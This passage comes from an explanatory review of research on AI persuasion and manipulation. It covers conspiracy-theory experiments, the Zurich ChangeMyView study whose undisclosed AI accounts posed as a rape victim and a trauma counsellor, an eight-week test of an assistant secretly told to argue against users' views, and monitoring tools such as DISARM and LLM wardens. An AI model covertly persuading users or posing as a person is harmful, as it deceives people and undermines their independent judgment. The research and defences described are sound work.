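True claims got their largest advantage over false ones from the rules the model followed. An instruction to be accurate made GPT-4o about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and GPT-5.2's built-in behaviour led it to debunk them in most cases when it was asked to promote them. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, and developers can release very capable models without such limits, as they did with Claude, Grok and Gemini.

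Correction also worked well, though under nearly ideal conditions. After the model had promoted a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told participants that the model might have used false information. Participants then talked with a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead, and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief typically fell below its starting point. Outside an experiment, people rarely learn within minutes that someone has misled them, and the person correcting them rarely has a transcript.

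Without outside correction, people may not notice even a long run of bad advice. In one of Jones and colleagues' experiments, the model argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations with some participants, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against a correct answer that the participant was very sure of. These are the shares who gave up their correct answer:

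| Earlier advice | Participants learned the right answer each time | Participants got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Feedback taught people to distrust the bad adviser. Without it, they followed the bad adviser at least as often as the good one. But feedback also made the good adviser more dangerous once it began to mislead them. A model that people trust because it has been right about train times and recipes could more easily mislead them about a vaccine.

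In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, whether the model argued for the conspiracy theory or against it. Frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views made no reliable difference.

Participants did favour truth in what they were willing to say publicly. In the experiment with the newer models, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to post it. After debunking, the proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the proportion who would post in favour rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was clearly distinguishable from chance.

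Private belief had moved about as far in both directions, so belief alone can't explain the difference. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about claims they might have to defend in public, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. That caution would slow the spread of a false claim, but it wouldn't protect a person who has just come to believe it.

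## Do the effects hold outside paid experiments?

Researchers usually pay people to read a counterargument or discuss one with a model. Outside a study, most people never begin such a reading or conversation, and those who do can leave when they get bored. A model can therefore be very persuasive in an experiment and still change few minds among the general public.

### Reach, willingness and effect

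The effect of a persuasion campaign on public opinion depends on how many people it reaches, how many of those take part in a conversation, and how far the conversation moves each of them:

average change = share reached × share of those who take part × average change per participant

Take an invented example. A city of 1,000,000 voters is deciding whether to build a tram line, and supporters of the line advertise a chatbot that argues for it. The advertisement reaches 300,000 people, 1% of them have a conversation, and support among those 3,000 rises by 10 percentage points. Across the city, support rises by

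0.30 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.03 percentage points,

or 300 people. Now suppose a television advertisement interrupts a football match that 600,000 people are watching, and raises their support by only 0.1 points. That gives 0.60 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.06 points, or 600 people. The chatbot is 100 times as persuasive per person, but it wins over half as many people.

Effects also fade, and only the change that remains when people vote can affect the result. People who agree to argue with a chatbot about trams may be more open-minded or more stubborn than their neighbours, so a study of paid volunteers may misjudge the effect on those neighbours.

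### What does it cost to persuade one person?

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* measures how willing people are to talk to a chatbot and how much it costs to recruit them. The researchers bought advertisements on Meta that invited people to chat with a bot, then others that offered $1 for a conversation. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through the paid survey site Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of a YouTube advertisement that viewers can't skip.

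In the researchers' earlier survey experiment, a conversation raised support for in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. To estimate the cost per person persuaded, they divided the cost of a conversation by the 5-point effect. With the advertisement that offered $1, a conversation cost $2.64, which works out to $2.64 / 0.05 ≈ $53 per person persuaded.

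| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

The chatbot looks cheaper than the video only because the researchers assumed that the video's effect would shrink outside the experiment and the chatbot's would not. A video had also produced a lasting effect of about 5 points in the survey experiment, but people watch less carefully at home, so the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of that effect would remain. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest, 1%, and left the chatbot's effect at its full size. With the median answer, the video would persuade someone for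 about $7, which is less than the chatbot would cost. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14%, it would cost roughly $340 to $530 per person persuaded. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people recruited on Prolific engaged with it more than people who came from Meta.

This test also produced the claim that only 73 of 8,000 people chose to talk politics with an AI. Meta showed the paid offer to 8,253 users. Of these, 102 typed at least one message to the chatbot and 73 typed at least two, or about one user in 113. The figure is a response rate to an advertisement, and many of the other 8,180 people probably scrolled past without reading the offer rather than deciding against a political conversation. However, the prospect of a dollar may have raised the rate, as may the fact that the advertisement came from a university, which people tend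 to trust more than a campaign.

At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade 57,000 people. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so recruiting there would persuade about 5,500 people at most. In surveys, newer models have since become more persuasive than campaign videos. That would lower the cost per person persuaded, but a better argument doesn't make anyone more likely to click on the advertisement.

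### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They ran accounts on ChangeMyView that posted model-written replies as if a person had written them.

In *Can AI Change Your View?*, the system skipped posts that required knowledge of events after 2023 and randomly assigned the rest to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models saw only the post. For personalised replies, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies, and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament.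 The account posted the winner after a delay, typically about 15 minutes.

| Reply | Share that earned a delta | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human commenters | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The human figure includes careless replies, so it is not very hard to beat. But the personalised replies also had a higher success rate than 98% of the forum's experts, users who had earned at least 30 deltas. Speed doesn't seem to explain the result, because it held when the researchers accounted for how soon each comment appeared.

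The missing posts are a larger problem. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted, which left 478. Assuming these were split evenly among the three conditions, the accounts earned about 70 deltas. Even if comments on the deleted posts earned none, the success rate would be 70/1,061, or about 6.6%, which is still roughly twice the human rate. So the advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

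None of the posters had consented, though the university's ethics committee had approved the study. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but the researchers planned to tell the community only when the study was over. They wrote that one of them had reviewed every comment to make sure none was harmful or unethical. But according to Linch, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

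When the researchers disclosed the experiment, the moderators complained to the university and, in April 2025, told the forum's users. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers gave up their plan to publish. The remaining account of the results is a short summary they wrote while the experiment was still running.

Linch considers the study unethical but argues that the lying makes it a better guide to real misuse, since people who want to manipulate others won't ask for consent or forbid their models to lie. That is a good reason to take the result seriously, but the lying also makes it impossible to tell how much of the success came from the arguments and how much from the invented lives. For example, a comment claiming to be from a victim of sexual violence may well receive a delta because the poster doesn't want to contradict a victim.

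ChangeMyView is also about as favourable a setting as a persuader could find outside a laboratory, because its posters have asked strangers to challenge their views. The forum's delta rates are therefore weak evidence of how often such comments would persuade people who haven't asked for counterarguments. However, no ChangeMyView user raised the suspicion that these comments came from an AI, so undisclosed AI accounts may go unnoticed on other forums too.

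### Eight weeks with a quietly persuasive assistant

The best evidence on everyday use comes from Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a working assistant with web search, image generation and voice, and had people use it for ordinary tasks. The assistant then argued against one of each user's political opinions without telling them it was doing so.

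The topic was universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whether or not they work. Velez and colleagues chose it because few Americans have firm views about it and it fits into conversations about jobs, money or automation. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another chatbot could bring a summary of their preferences, so that the new assistant had this information from the start.

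For the first four weeks, the assistant had no instructions about basic income, and participants' trust in it rose slightly. In the third week, the researchers also tested it on another subject. They paid participants to discuss social media with it, and randomly assigned it to present social media either favourably or evenly. The favourable version moved opinions 0.17 SD further in favour of social media than the even one. After the four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups:

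- **Hidden persuasion (1,422 people).** For eight weeks, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the participant's view of basic income whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. It could do so at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two.
- **Control (1,106 people).** The assistant had no such instructions.
- **One open conversation (632 people).** These participants used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks. In the final survey, they then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

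Suppose someone in the hidden persuasion group supports basic income and asks for help with a budget after losing a job. The assistant would help with the budget, then might mention that some people propose a monthly payment for everyone, but that it would be expensive and send money to people who don't need it.

Such openings were rare. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers therefore added an economic news story to the daily summary and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups. By the end of the eight weeks, 60% of the hidden persuasion group had seen at least one mention. The assistant raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations.

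These are the effects on opinion, each compared with people who had received no persuasion:

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in SD | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues preregistered, but the margin of error runs from 0.00 to 0.07 SD. For the one-percentage-point estimate, the range is −1.6 to 3.7 points. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks showed no detectable effect and no sign of one building up.

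### Why was the hidden effect so small?

Rarity is only part of the answer. Being in the hidden persuasion group raised the share of people who received at least one argument on the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had moved as far as people did after an open conversation, the average change would have been

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 SD.

The overall effect was 0.034 SD, so the arguments that people did receive must have been weak too. Velez and colleagues estimate that these arguments had an effect of 0.068 SD on the people who received them, about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation.

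One likely reason is that the assistant had little space. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a hidden conversation and 212 words in an open one. However, participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest openings, but their opinions did not change any more.

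The models' ability to persuade doesn't seem to be the problem. In a separate test on Prolific, single open conversations about basic income with the two models behind the assistant moved opinions by 0.56 SD (DeepSeek V3.2) and 0.82 SD (Claude Sonnet 5).

The comparison with 0.36 SD also favours the open conversation because participants rated their opinion straight after it, while a hidden argument might have appeared weeks before the final survey. The estimated effect on people who received an argument was 0.14 SD among those who had an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, and 0.087 SD among those who had one within a week. This pattern is consistent with the effect fading, but the groups depend on what participants happened to talk about, so comparing them isn't a fair test.

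Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up four weeks later, which could have shown how much of each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the effect of hidden persuasion was so small. The tenfold gap between the two kinds of persuasion was therefore measured only on the day of the survey. It might have been much narrower after a month, since the effects of open conversations have faded substantially in other studies.

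### Did people notice?

Users in the hidden persuasion group rated the assistant about 0.13 points higher on five-point scales for bias and intent to persuade than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried hidden persuasion could drive customers away.

The effects may hold outside paid experiments, but the evidence is thin. The treatment group trusted the assistant about as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, an incentive to stay that ordinary customers don't have. A drop of 0.14 points in willingness to continue might mean many cancellations or almost none.

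Paying participants probably also made the hidden persuasion look stronger than it would be in ordinary use, because it kept them talking. So did the added economic news and the choice of a topic on which people are easier to persuade. Velez and colleagues would expect an even smaller effect on topics where people have firmer views, such as abortion or a presidential election.

Other features of the experiment may have made the effect look weaker. The researchers instructed the assistant to be discreet, but a company could order a more forceful argument at the risk of discovery. They changed only the assistant's instructions, while a company could also train its model to persuade or have it draw on slanted sources. Participants had used the assistant for only a month before the persuasion began, and they knew from the consent form that they might see persuasive material. One experiment on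 one issue can't show the net effect of these influences.

### How often do people bring up politics?

A chatbot has its best opportunity to influence political opinions when the user raises a political subject. In the Velez experiment, abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Only about 0.7% of conversations concerned the 2026 midterm elections, although the experiment ran in the months before them. Velez and colleagues also cite Anthropic figures showing that, in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and that users asked for a recommendation on how to vote in 0.01%.

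*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, found that around one in eight British voters turned to chatbots for answers around the 2024 general election. This can be consistent with the shares of political conversations above, because someone who has one conversation about party manifestos and 200 about recipes counts as a voter who used AI, though only about 0.5% of their conversations are political. For persuasion, the number of people matters more than the share of conversations, since a single long exchange can move an opinion. The institute also found little evidence that these conversations left people less informed.

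A chatbot with no instructions to persuade seems to have little effect even when politics comes up. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss policy issues with models. A model told to argue for one side moved attitudes by more than 10 percentage points compared with one without such instructions. They detected no persuasion by the uninstructed models, even though the models' answers often leaned strongly left or right on particular topics. They could also rule out any effect as large as the minimum they had set in advance as meaningful. The main risk therefore comes from people deciding to use models to persuade.

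### Campaigns

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, according to Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. That was more than 3,000 times the roughly $60,000 they spent in the 2024 election cycle. About 90% of the 2026 advertisements came from groups linked to the Republican Party. Two weeks before the vote, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no notice that they contained AI-generated material.

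The spending shows how heavily campaigns promoted the advertisements, but not whether anyone changed their mind. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but the video has little in common with the conversations in persuasion experiments because the viewer can't reply.

Text messages are closer to those experiments. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), the head of the company Akillion describes bots that can discuss police reform, education or taxes with voters on a candidate's behalf. These bots sound like the candidate, talk with thousands of people at once and record what each person wants, which the campaign can use in later messages. Some people in the political texting industry told NPR that this would be revolutionary, while others thought campaign texts were annoying and AI wouldn't improve them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns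 that used AI texting to hear from more voters, and only sometimes to persuade them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, cites one campaign's results from the CBS News report. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, so 17 to 34 of every 10,000 voters texted had a long exchange. If each of those exchanges raised support by 10 percentage points, the campaign would gain about two or three supporters per 10,000 texts. Even this small gain assumes that the people who replied did not already support it.

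### Covert influence operations

OpenAI has published reports since 2024 on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT to produce propaganda. According to Tadepalli, none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. Many of them had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

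People can't be persuaded by posts they never see, so a low score is good evidence that an operation failed. A high score would be weak evidence of success, because people also share propaganda to mock it. The reports cover only operations that OpenAI caught, so a careful operation that ran an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in them, even if it worked.

More recently, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against export controls and for letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that a stock phrase from an unknown account has ever changed anyone's mind. Tadepalli may be right about accounts that people recognise as fake, but readers wouldn't notice the convincing ones. The Zurich accounts earned dozens of deltas from people who didn't know they were arguing with a program.

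Olejnik, a security and privacy researcher, argues that AI changes the risk itself and doesn't merely give campaigns better tools. Because automated campaigns are cheap and can keep a persona consistent, they can run continuously, address very small groups and adapt as they go, which previously only well-funded states could do. This argument about cost is plausible and explains why the volume of propaganda may keep rising even if most of it fails, but it isn't evidence that the propaganda persuades anyone.

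### The case for restraint

Tadepalli and Simon both accept that models are persuasive in experiments but doubt that this gives them much influence elsewhere. Simon thinks changing a view that someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. Making persuasive text easier to produce doesn't remove either obstacle. These limits also apply to good uses, since a chatbot that talks people out of conspiracy theories helps only those who agree to talk with it.

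Tadepalli similarly argues that study participants volunteer their time and treat the model as a trusted source by default. He adds that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The conspiracy experiments are evidence against this second claim, because most of their participants were confident believers and still shifted their views.

He also looks for evidence of persuasion in the election results. Groups on the Republican side bought most of the AI advertising, so he reasons that if AI messages had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

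This result rules out an enormous effect but not a small one. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, and a four-point polling error would hide a half-point gain. Most of the money went on advertisements, so we can learn little from the result about conversations. The campaigns' own assessment is somewhat more informative. Tadepalli reports that they acknowledged the AI advertisements weren't very effective.

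*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly predicts that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits, because most people will go on consuming little political news however much of it machines produce. This is a forecast, but it is consistent with the rates at which people answered the Meta advertisement and the campaign texts.

### When could a small effect matter?

A small average effect can still decide a close election. Velez and colleagues make this point about their own result. They compare its size to the effect of campaign advertisements on how voters see a candidate, which campaigns spend large sums to obtain.

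A company that runs a popular chatbot wouldn't need to spend much to reach voters. It wouldn't have to buy advertisements or wait for voters to answer a text, because people already use the chatbot every day, and a change to the chatbot's instructions would reach all of them at once. The difficulty would be bringing up the subject without being noticed.

In another invented example, 4,000,000 people vote in an election for governor, and half of them use the same chatbot. If a hidden instruction moved 1 in every 100 users from one candidate to the other, the number of changed votes would be

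4,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 20,000.

Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them would change by 40,000 votes, or 1 percentage point. The true figure would probably be lower, because the 1% comes from the basic income experiment, where it was indistinguishable from zero and the issue was chosen because opinions on it are easy to move. But elections are sometimes decided by less than 1 percentage point, and there would be no advertisement or suspicious account for anyone outside the company to notice.

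Companies can make such changes, and at least one chatbot has behaved as if someone had made one. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed quickly because the claims had nothing to do with their questions. An assistant that raised a subject only when it was relevant would be harder to catch, but in the Velez experiment such an assistant was also much less persuasive. Aldahoul and colleagues worry most about models controlled by private companies or governments, which could choose the side a model takes with every user.

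## What limits the use of models to manipulate opinion?

A person talking to a chatbot usually can't see its instructions. If a company has told the chatbot to push a product or a policy, the conversation may still look like ordinary help. Researchers have tested several tools that help people notice such hidden persuasion. Company rules and laws are meant to prevent it, but there is much less evidence that they work.

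### Chatbots with a hidden aim

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied hidden aims in everyday advice. Each of the 1,035 British and American participants chose a question they might ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" Before and after discussing it with GPT-4o, they rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

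Some participants got a model with a harmful hidden aim, such as selling them something. Others got one that secretly steered them towards a choice meant to be good for them, and a control group got one with no hidden aim. Each version came in two forms, with and without information about the participant's background, personality and values, which made six conditions.

Harmful aims roughly doubled the odds of a participant moving towards the harmful belief. This result is more useful than the average rating change of 15.7 points, which doesn't measure the effect of manipulation because it pools all six conditions, including the controls, and ignores the direction of each change.

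Shen and colleagues tested whether existing methods for detecting manipulation could identify the conversations that had changed people's beliefs most. Of nine automatic scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the size of the change, and only weakly (0.14). The test put the detectors at somewhat of a disadvantage because it treated changes away from the model's aim the same as changes towards it.

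Asking a model to predict each person's final rating worked somewhat better. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.46, but they missed by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for a forecast that nobody would change. A company that wants to know how much its chatbot shifts beliefs therefore still has to ask people.

### Pointing out the tactics

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested whether warnings during a chatbot conversation protect people. Their interface, DISARM, interrupts after the chatbot's third reply with a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each suspect reply shows whether it uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure.

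If the chatbot writes, "Very few people know about this fund yet," a user who clicks on the reply sees that phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic (scarcity), a sentence on how it may affect them, and the hidden aim it may serve. A summary like a food label shows how many replies have used such tactics.

All 488 participants talked with a version of Gemini that had a harmful hidden aim. Their beliefs moved 15.3 points towards that aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%. Allowing for the margin of error, the difference is between about 8 and 16 points.

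The true reduction may be larger than 78%. Participants picked from topics they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate the same topic again. If this effect caused 2 points of the rise in each group, the manipulation moved people 13.3 points without the warnings and 1.3 points with them, a reduction of 90%.

The bigger problem is that DISARM had information a real user would lack. The researchers made the chatbot choose its tactic and aim before writing each reply, and the interface used that plan. When they had a separate model identify the tactics from the text alone, its agreement with human annotators was barely above chance (0.01 to 0.11, where 0 is chance). The annotators agreed with each other only moderately (0.35 to 0.49). The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings could do if somebody could produce them.

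It also can't show which part of the interface helped. A notice that the chatbot may be manipulative might have produced much of the benefit alone, without any tags or explanations. In the earlier test with GPT-4.1, a warning alone removed about a quarter of the change, though that model argued openly.

Most people didn't confront the chatbot, even though they could see the tags. Of the 1,927 messages that DISARM users sent, about 40% showed no resistance, 28% disputed what the chatbot had written, and fewer than 5% questioned its motives. People who went along with the chatbot more often moved further towards its aim, though they may have been easier to persuade.

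### A second model that watches the conversation

A warning system that works on other people's chatbots has to rely on the conversation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) built one from an ordinary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. This "warden" reads each exchange and either stays silent or sends the user private advice. It can't see the chatbot's reasoning or block its replies.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with help from the newer Gemini 3 Flash. They chose between two job candidates, decided which files a coding assistant could open, picked a business strategy and invested in one of three funds. In two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the assistant had a hidden aim, such as steering the user to a fund with a high broker's fee. This is closer to salesmanship than to political argument, but the experiment has the advantage of measuring decisions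 instead of ratings.

The manipulative assistant succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points in the investment task, 39 in the file access task and 38 in the business strategy task. The drop in the hiring task was only 19 points, which could be due to chance.

The warden was an older and weaker model than the assistant it monitored. This matters because the newest models may also be the best manipulators, and a defence that needed an even better model would always come too late. In simulations where language models also played the users, the weakest wardens cut the manipulators' success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%, and the strongest cut it to 10.8%. But Wachowiak and colleagues found that simulated users were poor substitutes for people, so the human experiment deserves more weight.

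### Hearing both sides

Neither tool gives the user the arguments that the chatbot left out, but a second chatbot that argues the opposite case might. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on claims about COVID-19.

 

Half of the study's 68 judges accepted the scientific consensus on the disease, and half doubted it. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as claims about how well homemade masks work. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right about half the time.

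Debates raised the share of correct judgments from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single adviser it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges who accepted the consensus gained most from the debates. Sceptical judges also did better after debates, but the difference from the single-adviser sessions could be due to chance.

An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat. The study's detailed results make it possible to separate its good advice from its bad:

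| What the judge heard | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two advisers, on opposite sides | 63% | 70% |

An honest adviser therefore helped more than a debate did. If an adviser is right in a share *q* of cases, the expected accuracy is 37.4 + 46.5 × *q*, which reaches the debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 0.70. If the adviser is right more often than that, listening to it alone works better than a debate, assuming people treat it as these judges did. Using a debate limits the damage a bad adviser can do, but gives up some of the benefit of a good one.

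### Do these tools make people resist good advice?

A tool that makes people doubt everything would also stop manipulation, but it would lead them to reject honest advice too. *LLM Wardens* has the best evidence on this problem, because half of its assistants were honest. With a warden present, people followed the honest assistants to the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often.

The transcripts show that in the hiring task, the warden often mistook a fair discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it sometimes treated advice to seek the best expected return as suspicious. Its caution about files did less harm, because users typically offered the assistant fewer files instead of refusing.

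Whether the warden is worth having depends on how common manipulation is. If a share *p* of conversations has a hidden aim, the warden prevents 35.0 × *p* bad decisions per hundred conversations and causes 8.6 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

*p* = 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20.

If fewer than one conversation in five is manipulative, this warden causes more bad decisions than it prevents. That threshold is rough, because the 8.6 points come from only about 240 conversations, and because it counts all bad decisions equally, though losing your savings is worse than choosing a slightly too cautious fund. But in everyday use the share of manipulative conversations is probably far below one in five, so a warden would need to raise fewer false alarms before people would leave it on all day.

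How DISARM affects people's response to good advice is unknown, since every participant talked with a manipulative chatbot. By the end of the study, after the researchers had revealed the manipulation, both the people who had used DISARM and those who hadn't trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among those who had used DISARM.

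Debates may also make some corrections less likely. Among judges who were very confident in a wrong answer, 33% changed to the right one after a debate, compared with 42% after hearing a single adviser, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Judging influence without agreeing on the right opinion

Unlike claims about COVID-19, questions of tax policy have no checkable answers, so researchers can't score a shift in opinion about them as right or wrong. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes judging the process instead, using deliberative polls as the standard.

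In a deliberative poll, randomly chosen citizens give their opinions on some proposals, read balanced material, discuss the proposals in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they give their opinions again. People on the left and right can accept this as a fair way to change someone's mind, even though they may dislike the result.

The benchmark tests whether conversations with a model change opinions in the same pattern as a poll did. Suppose a poll raised support for ranked-choice voting, barely changed support for a carbon target and lowered support for a tax cut. A model would match the poll if it had the same effects, even if they were smaller, but not if it raised support for the tax cut. Somebody should investigate the cause of a mismatch like that.

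Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed a policy topic and the rest travel. The policy topics covered 65 proposals from four earlier polls, on subjects such as voting, energy, taxes and the behaviour of chatbots. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the policy conversations. This pattern did not appear after the conversations about travel.

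Deliberation had brought participants' opinions closer together in the polls, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed. After the conversations with models, opinions spread slightly further apart and the partisan gap did not narrow. The models may not have caused the increase in spread, which was not clearly larger than in the travel group. Still, people in a private chat with a model don't meet anyone from the other side, and meeting such people may be why deliberation moderates opinions.

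A match with the polls is only indirect evidence of legitimate influence. A model could produce the same average shifts in opinion through flattery or invented statistics, and Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that it may change minds in quite different ways than a discussion does. They therefore warn developers not to train models towards the benchmark. A model trained that way might learn to push people towards the polls' known results by whatever means worked.

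The experiment didn't test a model instructed to manipulate, so it can't show whether the benchmark would catch one. The method also requires a deliberative poll, which takes hundreds of people and a good deal of money, and none will exist yet for a new political dispute.

### What developers promise

The large developers publish frameworks that set out which dangers they test for and how they will respond. Their treatment of persuasion has changed several times.

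OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks: persuasion, cyberattacks, biological and similar weapons, and models acting on their own. It graded each from low to critical. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and tracked three areas. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer considered mass manipulation a critical risk.

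OpenAI's reasons were that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It pointed to its work on standards and state laws for recording where content comes from. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument wholly unconvincing. OpenAI is right that no developer can fix public debate alone, but no developer can prevent cyberattacks alone either, and OpenAI kept those in the framework.

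A year later, OpenAI (2026) addressed the risk again in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how the company meets new laws in California and the EU. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks and defines it to include influence operations and election interference. It describes three levels of capability that guide release decisions for cyberattacks and weapons, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and suggests that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

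Without a level, no test result would stop a release. The document's examples of severe harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, don't fit manipulation well either, because a campaign that changes the result of a referendum might cause no deaths or property damage.

Monitoring catches some misuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages, including one network that approached American doctors and other medical workers through their posts about golf. Opinion manipulation can be harder to detect than a scam, which leaves victims who may complain. If someone requests fifty arguments against a tram line, the text would look the same whether the request came from a covert campaign or a debating society.

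In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this level, and needs extra safeguards, if someone could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company is now committed to checking for this capability before release, but the framework doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial. The size of a change can also depend on when it is measured, since a shift of 14 points in a conversation with paid participants may shrink to 2 points within months.

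In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risks of highly persuasive models but made no commitments about them, because it thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Its usage policy forbids customers from running influence operations.

Companies can change these frameworks because they write them. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of its Preparedness Framework after an unreleased model reached external systems during a cyber test. Models' refusals have been just as changeable from one version to the next.

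### What European law forbids

The EU's AI Act is harder to rewrite. Its Article 5 has applied since February 2025 and bans some manipulative AI systems outright, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The ban has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
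- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

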